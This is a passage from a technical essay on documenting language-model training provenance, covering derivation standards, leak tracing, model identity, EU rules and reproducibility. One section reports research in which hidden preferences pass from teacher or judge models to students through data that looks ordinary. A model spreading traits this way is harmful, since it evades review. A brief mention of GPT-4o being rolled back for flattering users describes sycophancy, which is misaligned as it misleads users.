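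This mechanism suggests that teacher and student need to be alike, since the same direction can mean something else in another model. Cloud and colleagues' more specific theory is that, under certain conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher if both start from the same initial weights. They found no transfer between models that started from different weights. Tang and colleagues tested the requirement for the same initial weights with small open models, changing the weights and the training data separately. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

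| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: same initial weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 points |
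| OLMo: different initial weights, same data | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore does not strictly require shared initial weights, though it is much stronger when teacher and student come from the same finished model. In OLMo, sharing only the initial weights gave no advantage. The same-model advantage also became inconsistent when the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each token instead of from its written answers. Most of these experiments used a model with 160 million weights and concerned animal preferences, so the percentages are weak evidence about a frontier model.

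Other experiments are closer to what developers do. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary, unrelated requests, and a student trained on the answers became better at counting letters. A control student stayed at the original model's accuracy of 26.6%. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own answers, each scored by a judge model with a hidden preference. The preference passed to the student through the scores, but the experimenters detected no transfer when they built the judge on a different model.

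Reading the data would not reveal any of this. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number. In the Pythia models, the replacements still produced 40–92% of the original transfer, so no particular list carried what was transferred. A record that names the model behind each list or score would at least show where to look.

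### What a derivation link asserts

PROV treats derivation more cautiously than CRMdig does. W3C requires some influence for a derivation but does not specify how to establish it. In its example, an artist mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the picture does not derive from the paint, although the artist used it while making the picture.

In Marin's run, the team's rule skipped unusually large updates. On those steps, the program read a batch of examples but left the weights unchanged. A record can correctly state that the segment used those examples, but the weights do not derive from them in any ordinary sense. Most other batches influenced the weights at the step where they were read, though thousands of later steps may have erased that influence.

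PROV's consistency rules limit what software can conclude from a chain of such links. From any derivation, W3C's *prov constraints* allows the conclusion that the older entity influenced the newer one. But there is no rule that derivation is transitive:

wasDerivedFrom(c, b) and wasDerivedFrom(b, a) ⇏ wasDerivedFrom(c, a)

In January 2013, Moreau (2013), one of PROV's editors, told the working group that it had no consensus on whether derivation is transitive. Leaving transitivity out was sensible, at least for training. Suppose that a novel influences a model's style, the model writes some arithmetic exercises, and a second model trains on them. Both links are true, yet the novel may have had no effect on the second model.

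PROV also has no standard way to record how strong a link is. *The Da Vinci Code* and *Killer Instinct* would have the same kind of link to Llama, and a person compiling the record who wanted to distinguish them would have to add an attribute with a test result and the method used to obtain it. Without such a result, it is safer to link the weights to the data set as a whole and record only that the segment used the individual document.

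### Tracing exposure

If a file was an input to an event, all the event's outputs, and everything made from them, were exposed to that file. This conclusion requires no assumption about what the model learned. Doerr and Theodoridou use the same reasoning to trace images from a damaged camera, and it works just as well for a damaged data set.

Marin's 32B run provides a real fault to trace: the outdated file with GSM8K test questions, which the team discovered only after the Bison cooldown. In CIDOC CRM terms, the query for everything exposed to that file is:

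```
?exposed  (^P94 / P16 / P106*)+  :leakedFile
```

The query goes back from an item to the event that created it, then to the things that event used and their parts, and repeats these steps through earlier events. P16 "used specific object" is better here than CRMdig's narrower L10 "had input", because it also covers a teacher or judge model that someone entered as software. The query also needs P106 "is composed of", because the record may list the data mix as an input but not the leaked file inside it.

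The last three rows below are hypothetical.

| Item | Flagged? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bison weights | Yes | The segment used the leaked file |
| Bison's test scores | Yes | The evaluation used the Bison weights |
| Mantis weights, released as Marin 32B | No | The segment started from step 160,000, before the leak, and used new mathematics data |
| Chat model fine-tuned from Bison | Yes | It started from exposed weights |
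| Unrelated model trained on answers that Bison wrote | Yes | It used text from an exposed model |
| Model trained with Bison as the judge | Yes | It used scores from an exposed model |

Whether the query flags Marin's later 535B model depends on which files are in its source data sets and whether Bison wrote or scored any of the text. A file-level record could settle this, but the team's general account of removing benchmark questions cannot. The engineers also chose the data for Mantis after studying Bison's results. The query follows only files, so it misses this influence, but the record can include it as the motive for the new cooldown.

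The leak lowered Bison's GSM8K score, so a search for suspiciously high scores would have missed it. The drop was probably not a fluke, because Wei and colleagues found that models that had seen questions from another test, WinoGrande, in one format did worse on those questions when the format changed than on questions they had never seen.

The flagged list shows where to test first, and the rest of the record can help put the list in order. Bison was trained on the leaked file in the last sixth of its run, and the *Hubble* results suggest that traces of data used that late are the most likely to last. Among models trained on Bison's answers, those that started from Bison's weights or a close relative's should be tested first. They should not be the only ones tested, because Tang and colleagues found transfer between unrelated models.

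If a query doesn't find a file in a model's chain of derivation, that rules the file out only if someone has confirmed that every event in the chain lists all its inputs. The query is also of little use for a file that everyone has, such as a popular web page, because it would flag almost every language model. It is more useful for an outdated file on one team's cluster, where it would flag only a handful.

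## Whether a model is ever a finished object

Marin's Bison and Mantis weights are treated as two separate items in a search for leaked data, although both continue the same run. They are easy to separate because the team saved and named both sets. Most of the time, though, a model's weights during training have no name and last only a few seconds before the next update. After release, the developer may keep changing the weights under the same product name. Anyone compiling a record has to decide which of these changing things to describe.

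### What each standard requires

An event in CIDOC CRM needs limits. Bekiari and colleagues count a tree's germination as an event but not its continuous growth, and a hurricane but not the blowing of the wind. A run segment qualifies because it starts and stops at known steps and has an overall effect, the new weights. A model that its developer updates for years, with no planned end, is more like the growing tree. The compiler could record those years as an E4 Period, a broader class that also covers the Bronze Age, and put each update inside it as an event.

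An E12 Production has to succeed in making something new, but an E11 Modification can fail. A conservator who applies a solvent that dissolves nothing has still carried out a modification. Whether something counts as new depends partly on the compiler's interests. A broken piece of pottery may not deserve an entry until someone scratches a name on it and it becomes a voting token.

Persistent items have to be relatively stable, but the criteria for their identity vary. A person remains the same person even though every feature changes gradually over a lifetime, and even the DNA in some cells mutates. The identity of a version of a scientific paper depends on the exact arrangement of its symbols. Bekiari and colleagues let users choose the criteria that suit the reasoning they want to do. Users have less choice in CRMdig, because changing any bit makes a new digital object.

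An entity in W3C PROV has to be complete, but it doesn't have to be the last version. PROV defines generation as the completion of an entity's production. The entity doesn't exist before then, and activities can use it afterwards. The activity that produced it can continue, so an engineer can test the checkpoint from step 50,000 while training goes on. PROV also has a term, revision, for deriving a revised version from an original.

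### What one optimiser step does

An optimiser step replaces the weights in the chips' memory with slightly different ones. CRMdig treats a machine event as both a modification and a creation, so it can record that the step changed the state of the same memory and created a new digital object, distinct from the old weights. If nobody saved the old weights, they no longer exist. Recording that loss requires the general class E64 End of Existence, because CIDOC CRM's classes for destruction and transformation apply only to physical things.

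The CRMdig property L18 "has modified" does not suit a chip's working memory. It points to a D13 Digital Information Carrier, which Doerr and colleagues define as something designed to store digital objects persistently. A disk qualifies, but working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. The compiler can record changes to the chip with CIDOC CRM's broader P31 "has modified" and keep L18 for the disk that receives a checkpoint.

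In a large run, the weights are spread across thousands of chips, and some chips finish an update slightly before others. A copy made while only some have finished would mix two versions. PROV's definition of generation helps here, because the new weights count as an entity only when the last chip has finished.

Some steps produce no new weights, such as those where Marin's rule skipped an unusually large update. These steps are like the solvent that dissolved nothing, because each was meant to alter the weights but left the digital object unchanged.

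### How many objects a run leaves behind

Consider an invented but realistic run with 15 trillion tokens, 16 million tokens per batch and 70 billion weights. The number of steps is

15 × 10¹² ÷ (16 × 10⁶) = 937,500

One copy of the weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight. A full checkpoint that also stores a more precise copy of the weights and the optimiser's two running averages, each at four bytes per weight, takes up 14 bytes per weight.

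| What the developer keeps | Copies | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights only | 1 | 140 GB |
| Weights from every 1,000th step | 937 | 131 terabytes |
| Full checkpoint from every 1,000th step | 937 | 918 terabytes |
| Weights from every step | 937,500 | 131 petabytes |

An event record can list 937 outputs. Bekiari and colleagues would normally treat the printing of a thousand books as one production, and a run segment can likewise have hundreds of checkpoints as outputs.

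If the run lasted 90 days, each unsaved set of weights would exist for about eight seconds. Bekiari and colleagues expect people to be able to recognise a persistent item on separate occasions, and nobody could do that with weights that the next step overwrote. Doerr and colleagues also limit digital objects to items that someone documents as single units. A sensible rule is to give a set of weights its own entry only if someone saved it or another event used it, such as the start of a branch. In this run, that would reduce 937,500 possible entries to about 940.

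### Three things people call "the model"

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o. Three days later it began returning users to an earlier version because the new one flattered them too much. Both versions were called GPT-4o. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. The company blamed a change to code outside the language model, so the behaviour had changed without any change to the weights. To describe both incidents, a record needs separate entries for the weights, the named model and the deployed system.

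| Meaning of "the model" | What makes it a different thing | CIDOC CRM or CRMdig | PROV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | Any change to the numbers | D1 Digital Object | Entity with fixed values |
| Named model, such as GPT-4o | The developer's decision | No exact class | General entity with several versions |
| Deployed system | A change to the weights, standing instructions, filters or settings | D1 composed of other digital objects | Entity derived from each part |

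If an engineer saves the same weights in another file format, the bits change, so under CRMdig the result is a new digital object, even though the model is the same. CIDOC CRM lets whoever compiles the record state which level of symbols matters, such as bits, letters or pixels. For weights it would be the numbers, so the two files would carry the same symbolic object. Rounding the weights changes the numbers, so it creates both a new digital object and a new symbolic object.

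PROV's specialization looks like the natural link between a set of weights and a named model, but the timing causes a problem. Under the consistency rules that De Nies sets out, a general entity must exist at least as early as its specialization and last at least as long. Suppose that a developer finishes some weights in February, launches Model X with them in March, and keeps the file after retiring the product. These weights are older than Model X and outlive it, so they can't be a specialization of it. Model X as the developer served it from March can be:

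```
specializationOf(ex:modelX_March, ex:modelX)
specializationOf(ex:modelX_June, ex:modelX)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:modelX_March, ex:weightsA)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:modelX_June, ex:weightsB)
wasDerivedFrom(ex:modelX_June, ex:modelX_March, [prov:type='prov:Revision'])
```

The last line is correct only if the June version builds on the March one. If the June weights come from a new pre-training run, the two versions may have only the name in common. If the developer returns to the March weights in July, as OpenAI returned to an earlier GPT-4o, the file is the same entity as before. But Model X from July needs a new entry, because a PROV entity can't begin again after it has ended. The deployed system shouldn't be recorded as a specialization of the weights, because the weights are only one part of it and specialization doesn't link a whole to its parts.

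Librarians make a similar distinction between a work, such as *Hamlet*, and its expressions, such as the text of one edition or a German translation. One could treat Model X as the work and each set of weights as an expression. This is reasonable for small updates but fails when a developer puts an old name on weights from a new run, since a library would catalogue a new play with an old title as a new work. Another difficulty is that nobody can read two sets of weights to tell whether they belong to the same work, as a librarian can with two texts of *Hamlet*.

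A simpler solution is to treat the name as a label that the developer moves from one set of weights to another. CIDOC CRM has a class for this, E15 Identifier Assignment, which museums can use for inventory numbers. The Benaki Museum in Athens, for instance, replaced the number TA959a with GE34604 for a 17th-century lament cloth. There the cloth stayed the same and the identifier changed, whereas with Model X the identifier stays and the thing behind it changes:

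```
:juneUpdate   is a                         E15 Identifier Assignment
:juneUpdate   P14 carried out by           :developer
:juneUpdate   P4  has time-span            :june
:juneUpdate   P140 assigned attribute to   :weightsB
:juneUpdate   P37 assigned                 "Model X"
```

A matching event with P38 "deassigned" removes the name from the March weights. Someone reading a May safety test of "Model X" can then find out which weights the testers used. The name can also belong to two sets of weights at once, as when a developer tries out an update on some of its users.

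Some compilers may still want to treat the named model as a thing in its own right, with its own intended uses and history. A museum collection is then a better comparison than a statue. According to Bekiari and colleagues, a collection keeps its identity through the continuity of its development plan rather than through any essential item, and a fundamental change of plan may turn it into a new collection. Model X could likewise survive many small updates and end when the developer starts again with a new design. The class for collections, E78 Curated Holding, covers only physical things, so it would not suit Model X itself. A developer's archive of checkpoints would qualify, because Bekiari and colleagues count even a digital library as physical on the grounds that someone has to keep the disks.

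### Failed runs, branches and merges

If a training job crashes at step 300, before saving a checkpoint, its logfile still counts as the digital object that CRMdig requires a machine event to create. If there is no log either, the person recording the run can use CIDOC CRM's E5 Event or E7 Activity. An event needn't leave anything permanent behind, as with an unrecorded performance, but there must be some evidence that it happened. A run that finishes with a useless model has still created weights, and neither standard requires them to be useful.

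Branching makes it hard to follow a model as one continuing object. If engineers copy a checkpoint and train the two copies differently, both results have an equal claim to be the original model. They can't both be identical with it, because they would then be identical with each other. This problem doesn't arise for the weights, since the checkpoint and the two results are simply three digital objects linked by two derivations. The developer decides which result gets the model's name, as Marin's team did when it released Mantis and not Bison.

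Averaging the weights of two checkpoints differs from most ways of combining physical things because the originals cannot be recovered from the result alone. When a jeweller set the Koh-i-Noor diamond in the crown of Queen Elizabeth the Queen Mother, the diamond remained a separate part that another jeweller could remove. But if a weight is 0.2 in one checkpoint and 0.6 in the other, the merged value is 0.4, which is also the average of 0.1 and 0.7. The record should therefore list the two checkpoints as inputs to the merge, not as components of the result.

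### The museum's answer

A curator could fairly reply that museums have long recorded unfinished and changing objects, such as the seventh state of Rembrandt's 1658 etching *Woman sitting half dressed beside a stove*. A state is a version of the image that the artist makes by altering the copper plate and printing from it again. Bekiari and colleagues classify the making of this state as a Production, a Creation and also a Transformation, an event that ends one physical thing and begins another. They therefore count a new item even though Rembrandt reworked the same piece of copper. A cataloguer can enter the earlier states in the same way, without waiting to find out which is the last.

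An etching is a closer parallel to a training run than the Borghese portrait is. The plate corresponds to the weights in memory, since each change overwrites what was there, and the printed sheets correspond to saved checkpoints. Print scholars identify states from the surviving sheets rather than counting every stroke of the needle, which supports a record based on checkpoints and run segments. But a scholar can see what Rembrandt changed by comparing two sheets, whereas two checkpoints differ by billions of small numerical changes whose effects only tests can show. Most checkpoints are saved on a timer or step count, so they don't mark a meaningful change the way a new state does.

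A developer could list the versions of Model X much as Rhizome, a New York organisation that collects and preserves internet art, can list variants of one artwork. An internet artwork may exist as the artist's live website, an archived copy and a restored version that runs in an old browser. In 2019, Lozana Rossenova, Karin de Wild and Dragan Espenschied drew on work at Rhizome to propose using PROV to document internet art.

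Conservators also have to decide what a changing artwork must keep in order to remain the same work. Pip Laurenson, then at Tate, argued in 2006 that installations based on video or software resemble musical performances, in that they can differ from one showing to the next if they keep certain work-defining properties, which the artist can help to specify. There is no agreed list of such properties for a language model. A developer may consider an updated model the same product because its test scores have not dropped, while a user who relied on its tone may disagree.

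The heritage reply is convincing for weights, because museums can describe a thing that has no final version, and software can handle 940 checkpoints as easily as seven states of a print. For the named model, the reply provides ways to record versions but no criterion for when one model ends and another begins. It is weakest for deployed systems, whose instructions and filters may change often and without notice, leaving outsiders with nothing like a printed sheet to compare.

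### The European Union's definition

The EU's AI Act gives legal duties to the provider of a general-purpose model, so regulators have to decide what counts as one model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledges that distillation, merging and quantisation (rounding the weights) make a model hard to delimit, so it defines the model broadly. The model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, which builds its general capabilities. Any later development by the provider, or by someone acting for it, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether it happens before or after the model goes on the market. The provider has to keep the documentation up to date throughout, so in this legal sense the model isn't finished when it is released.

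The definition identifies a model by its pre-training run rather than its name. Two products with different names would be the same model if the same provider developed both from one run, and a new large run would begin a new model even if the provider kept the old name.

Another company that changes the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the danger that the most advanced models could pose to society at large. As a rough indication, the guidelines set the threshold at a change that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, passing this threshold never makes the original provider's own later work a new model.

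| Change | New digital object? | Result under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| One optimiser step | Yes | Same model |
| Fine-tuning by the provider | Yes | Same model |
| New standing instructions from the provider | Not for the weights | Same model |
| New large pre-training run by the provider | Yes | New model |
| Fine-tuning by another company, with 5% of the original computation | Yes | The company normally doesn't become a provider |
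| Further training by another company, with 40% of the original computation | Yes | The company normally becomes the provider of the modified model |

The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold, according to its *General FAQ*. A company whose fine-tuning exceeds it generally has to document only its own changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce that risk.

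These guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission can also amend them, and there is some confusion about whether it has. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), another law firm's update, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one passage and 18 July 2026 in another. The July date is probably an error for 18 July 2025, the publication date given on the official download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The April date is unexplained, but the update doesn't mention an amendment, and the rules it describes match the 2025 text.

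The guidelines treat failed experiments differently than an event record does. When a provider estimates whether its model has systemic risk, it counts the computation that trained each set of merged weights, but not computation that only taught its staff something. Marin's Bison branch would probably fall under this exception, although a history of the model should include it.

A modifier needs to know how much computation went into the original model. For many language models, the guidelines accept the approximation C ≈ 6PD, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For the invented run with 70 billion weights, this gives

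C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, so another company could train all the weights on up to 5 trillion more tokens before crossing the threshold. But if the company can't find or estimate the original figure, and the model doesn't have systemic risk, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations instead. The company would then cross it at about 79 billion tokens, roughly a sixtieth as many. To estimate the original figure and avoid this, the company would need only the number of weights and the number of training tokens from the original developer's record.

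## Whether a training run can be repeated

Repeating a training run and getting the same weights takes much more information than the two numbers needed to estimate its computation, and may be impossible even with that information. This is a problem only for CRMdig, which, unlike CIDOC CRM and PROV, requires repeatability in its definition of running a program.

### Where the assumption is

CIDOC CRM describes events that happened once. The 1930s restoration of the Borghese portrait can't be repeated, because the old panel no longer exists, but that doesn't make the record any worse. Under Bekiari and colleagues' rules, a second training run with the same files would be a second event even if its weights matched the first run's. PROV has no rule about repetition either, so an activity is valid even if it would give a different result tomorrow.

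In CRMdig, the fully determined task that Doerr and colleagues call a D10 Software Execution amounts to a function of three things:

output = f(digital input, software, generic properties of the device)

If two executions agree on all three, their outputs must be identical bit for bit, because changing any bit makes a new digital object. D3 Formal Derivation has the same condition, but the broader D7 Digital Machine Event does not.

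D10 allows the result to depend on the device's generic properties, so two kinds of chip may give different results, as long as each kind gives the same result every time. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) calls this weaker property "determinism". It reserves "reproducibility" for identical results on different hardware, which D10 doesn't require.

But a generic property belongs to a type of device, not to its state at one moment. If the weights depend on which part of a chip finished first, or on a fault in one chip, the run is a D7 rather than a D10. It is not a D11 measurement either, because outside influence is intended in a D11, and nobody wants the timing of a chip to affect a model.

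### What "used parameters" implies

A compiler can claim that a run was deterministic without meaning to. CRMdig has these rules:

L13 used parameters (x, y) ⇒ D10(x)

L24 created logfile (x, y) ⇒ D10(x)

L2 used as source (x, y) ⇒ D10(x)

Recording a learning rate with L13 therefore classifies the run as a D10, and so as a fully determined task. Conversely, a run that is not fully determined had, in CRMdig's terms, no parameters and created no logfile, even if engineers chose hundreds of settings and the job wrote gigabytes of logs. Doerr and colleagues can hardly have intended this.

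Software won't detect the problem, because the determinism condition appears only in the written definition of D10, and the class's only formal rule is D10(x) ⇒ D7(x). But a reader who searched for D10 events to find runs worth replaying would get every run for which a compiler had entered a setting with L13, whether or not the run was deterministic.

The easiest repair is the fallback mentioned for the Marin segment: a D7, with the settings as an ordinary input (L10) and the log as an ordinary output (L11). Doerr and colleagues state that the input of a D7 can be parameter settings, data or both, so L10 is correct for a configuration file. What the record loses is the difference between settings and data, and between logs and weights, but CIDOC CRM's P2 "has type" can restore it:

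```
:segment7   is a            D7 Digital Machine Event
:segment7   L10 had input   :config7
:config7    P2 has type     "training configuration"
:segment7   L11 had output  :log7
:log7       P2 has type     "logfile"
```

This works with CRMdig 5.0 as published, but the type describes the file rather than its use in a particular event. For example, a collection of code used as training data may well include other people's training configurations.

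Another option is a new subclass of D7 for training, with its own parameter property. But the new class isn't necessary, because the trouble comes from tying the property to D10. A general parameter property on D7, here called T1, would be enough if L13 became a special case of it:

L13(x, y) ⇒ T1(x, y) ⇒ L10(x, y)

Existing records would keep their meaning, and museum software could still find the settings through L10. Records of other programs with unpredictable timing could use T1 too.

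The CIDOC CRM group could also delete the determinism condition from D10, which would make every existing use of L13 safe. But readers could no longer take D10 to mean "repeatable", which goes against the principle that new knowledge should not undo old conclusions.

D7 with typed inputs is the best choice for now, and T1 would make a good proposal to the group. With either option, the person recording a run could enter it as D7 and add D10 only after someone had repeated the run and got the same bits. One successful repeat doesn't prove determinism, since a timing error might appear once in a thousand runs, but it is better evidence than a settings file. Under this rule, the Marin segment written out earlier would be a D7, because its D10 label is based on a general description of the training program.

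### Why runs diverge

Computers usually do the arithmetic of training in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits. The common format float32 keeps 24 binary digits. Near 100 million, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Adding the same three floating-point numbers in a different order can produce a different result. Training consists largely of long sums, which GPUs split into parts and add in parallel.

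Rounding gives the same result if the operations happen in the same order, so it doesn't by itself make a training run unrepeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical bits every time.

*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains how that happens. In some GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. Kernels that compute gradients for attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, often work this way. Training software may also choose between several kernels by timing them, so the choice can change when the machine is busy.

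Changing the number of chips can also change the results, because it changes where each sum is split. Rhyner and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on two GPUs, and repeating the run gave identical bits. On four GPUs, some of the model's predictions differed even before training began, and the loss then took a slightly different course. With MXFP4, a 4-bit number format that makes training cheaper, 18 times as many predicted tokens changed as with a standard 16-bit format. Such formats could make future runs harder to repeat.

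Changing the type of hardware introduces further differences. Donaghy and colleagues note that a chip can round once or twice when computing a × b + c. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU.

Tiny differences grow quickly. Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, changed one number in a model's input for one token by the smallest possible amount. The resulting change in the model's probabilities for later tokens was 69–91% as large as the usual difference between two separate programs running the same weights.

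Long runs also suffer hardware faults. A chip with silent data corruption returns a wrong number without reporting an error. In *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, Google expected this to affect training every week or two. By the time of *Gemini 2.5* (2025), hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. Google's system continued on fewer groups of chips until the failed group recovered, which cut the delay from ten minutes or more to tens of seconds. But each change in the number of chips can alter how they split their sums. Unless the software gives the same result for any number of chips, a repeat would need the same failures at the same steps.

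Restarting a run can change the data it reads as well as the arithmetic. According to Donaghy and colleagues, the order of examples in ordinary data-loading software depends on the number of parallel workers. A job that resumes on fewer machines may therefore read different batches.

Reinforcement learning adds sources of variation between runs that are unrelated to rounding. In asynchronous training, some machines generate answers while others update the weights, so which version of the model writes each answer depends on timing. A model that searches the live web may get different results a week later. Human raters may score the same answer differently on another day.

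Logging can solve part of this. If engineers save every answer, search result and rating, these become inputs to the next update, which can again be recorded as a D10. Whoever compiles the record can enter the search and the rating as separate events that happened once, the kind of event CIDOC CRM was designed to record.

### How much repeated runs differ

Most of the evidence comes from small models because few teams can afford to train a large one twice. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a 300-million-weight model in each of three conditions.

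| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Order of the data | 0.0072 |
| Starting weights | 0.0076 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

If the two causes acted independently, varying both should give about √(0.0072² + 0.0076²) ≈ 0.0105. The measured figure is lower, which suggests that either change alone can produce most of the possible variation, although five runs per condition is a small sample.

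Results still vary when the seed is kept the same. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports eight repeat runs with the same seed and settings as the originals, on models with up to 720 million weights. The results differed by at most 0.0029, and the optimisers being tested still did better than the alternatives.

Models with similar loss can differ more widely in what they do, and their test scores vary more than their loss does. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the scores of fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed varied about twice as much as the test's sampling error, which was 3.4 percentage points for 1,000 questions. A gap of a few points between two fine-tuned models is therefore weak evidence that one recipe is better.

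*What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) compares runs with the same seeds on two machines, using small networks that classify the nodes of a graph. For one type of network, accuracy changed by 0.59–0.89 points on average, about half the expected gap between two different seeds. For another type, the average change was 1.63–1.88 points, and the accuracy of one run changed by 7.5 points. The software version also differed between the machines, so either the machine or the software could be responsible.

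Even the same weights can get different scores. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a test of a 7-billion-weight model in which changing the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation altered accuracy by up to nine points. An evaluation event should therefore record these three settings too.

In reinforcement learning, rounding can determine whether a run succeeds. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights on mathematics, using one program to write answers and another to update the weights. The two programs computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. After about 220 steps the training began to collapse, and accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300. When the team made the probabilities match exactly, the model kept improving through step 300. These are single runs, so they don't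 show how often such a collapse would happen.

### Methods for exact repetition

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls getting bit-exact results from large models a "tractable engineering problem". Recent work largely supports this, though the resources required vary widely.

One method is to fix the order of addition. In the training software for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each part of the GPU keeps its own subtotal when computing attention gradients, and the program then adds the subtotals in a set order. The developers, who trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights on 33 trillion tokens, report "minimal performance overhead". But *DASH* (2026) found that deterministic attention could reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. It offers a schedule that makes the backward pass of attention up to 1.28 times as fast.

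A fixed order of addition may still break when the number of chips changes. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the work so that each GPU computes complete results or, where that isn't practical, by converting values to integers before adding them, since integer addition gives the same answer in any order. Their system, Unimatch, takes 0.98–1.04 times as long per step as the unmodified software, whereas an agreed order of addition can reduce training throughput by up to 91%. But Unimatch guarantees identical bits only for the model's probabilities, and the gradients can still depend on how the GPUs divide long texts.

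Rhyner and colleagues' method, CertiSum, works because a sum that fits in the available digits needs no rounding. With 27 binary digits instead of 24, the computer could store 10⁸ + 1 exactly, and both orders in the earlier example would give 1. Numbers in a 4-bit format have so few digits that 99.2% of the matrix multiplication results in their test needed no more than 24. CertiSum checks whether a sum fits and uses a slower, exact method if it might not. In a test of 200 steps, the weights matched bit for bit on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

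Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh proposed a different approach in 2024. The first machine computes with extra precision, rounds each result and records which way it rounded the borderline cases. A second machine repeats the computation and uses the log to round those cases the same way. The researchers used this method to repeat the training of a model with 117 million weights exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU.

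The longest run designed for exact repetition on other hardware produced Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 GPUs for nearly 28 days. Their software fixes the order of every sum, calculates each random number from the seed and its position, and keeps the data in the same order for any number of machines. Anyone can replay a step on an NVIDIA GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer.

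The run took place in seven segments, each restarted from a saved checkpoint. Some steps therefore ran twice, and the team checked each restart by comparing the hashes of the two versions. Training was 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with ordinary optimised software. The team used 8-bit arithmetic to avoid a greater slowdown, and the final loss differed by about 0.2 from that of a 16-bit version.

| Method | What can change without changing the bits | Extra time | Largest use |
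|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic mode of Megatron Core, a training library | Nothing | 2% | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V4's kernels | Position of a text in the batch | "Minimal" | 1.6 trillion weights, 33 trillion tokens |
| Unimatch | Number of GPUs and division of work, for probabilities only | −2% to 4% | 300 steps, 30 billion weights |
| CertiSum | Number of GPUs, AMD or NVIDIA chips | 12–77% | 200 steps, 8 billion weights |
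| Open-1B | Number of machines, type of processor | 420–580% | 80,957 steps, 1.61 billion weights |

The figure for Megatron Core comes from Rhyner and colleagues' comparison of methods. The percentages have different baselines, so they give only a rough ranking. DeepSeek's work shows that a developer can use deterministic kernels on a very large run, but it doesn't show that the run can be repeated. The evidence of repeatability is much better for Open-1B, which has about a thousandth as many weights as DeepSeek's model.

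Developers want exact repetition mainly for finding errors. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes a tool used at ByteDance that compares two training runs and finds the first operation where their bits differ. It diagnosed more than twenty problems, including silent data corruption, and cut diagnosis time from days to minutes. Google's engineers immediately replay any suspicious step of a Gemini run. If only the first attempt was corrupted, the replay can be classed as a D10 but the original only as a D7, although both used the same program and files.

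### Three grades of repeatability

"Repeatable" can mean that a second run gives the same bits, similar results or the same answer to a research question. Each requires recording different facts.

| Grade | Test | Facts to record |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise replay | The weights are identical | Exact files for the starting weights, optimiser state, data and code; seeds and data order; type, number and arrangement of chips; software versions and settings; faults and restarts; saved answers, tool results and ratings |
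| Statistically similar results | Loss and scores fall within the normal spread between runs | Data mix, model design, settings and number of tokens; changes made during the run; results of several runs |
| Same conclusions | A comparison comes out the same way | What was compared and how; the results of every run, including failures |

Bitwise replay requires a long list of settings because small details can change the result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) had to hold the chip model, software versions, number format, kernel and division of work between GPUs constant to get identical outputs from finished models. For exact reinforcement learning on a small model, vLLM's *Reproducibility* gives instructions to uninstall one attention library and set three environment variables. Model cards rarely include these details, but a capture tool such as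 yProv4ML can record environment variables automatically.

To judge whether two runs are statistically similar, someone has to know the normal spread. With the standard deviation of 0.0082 from the 300-million-weight model, and assuming a normal distribution, the losses of two runs should differ by less than

1.96 × √2 × 0.0082 ≈ 0.023

in 95% of cases. A developer that trains its largest model only once has no such figure, and one from a small model may not apply.

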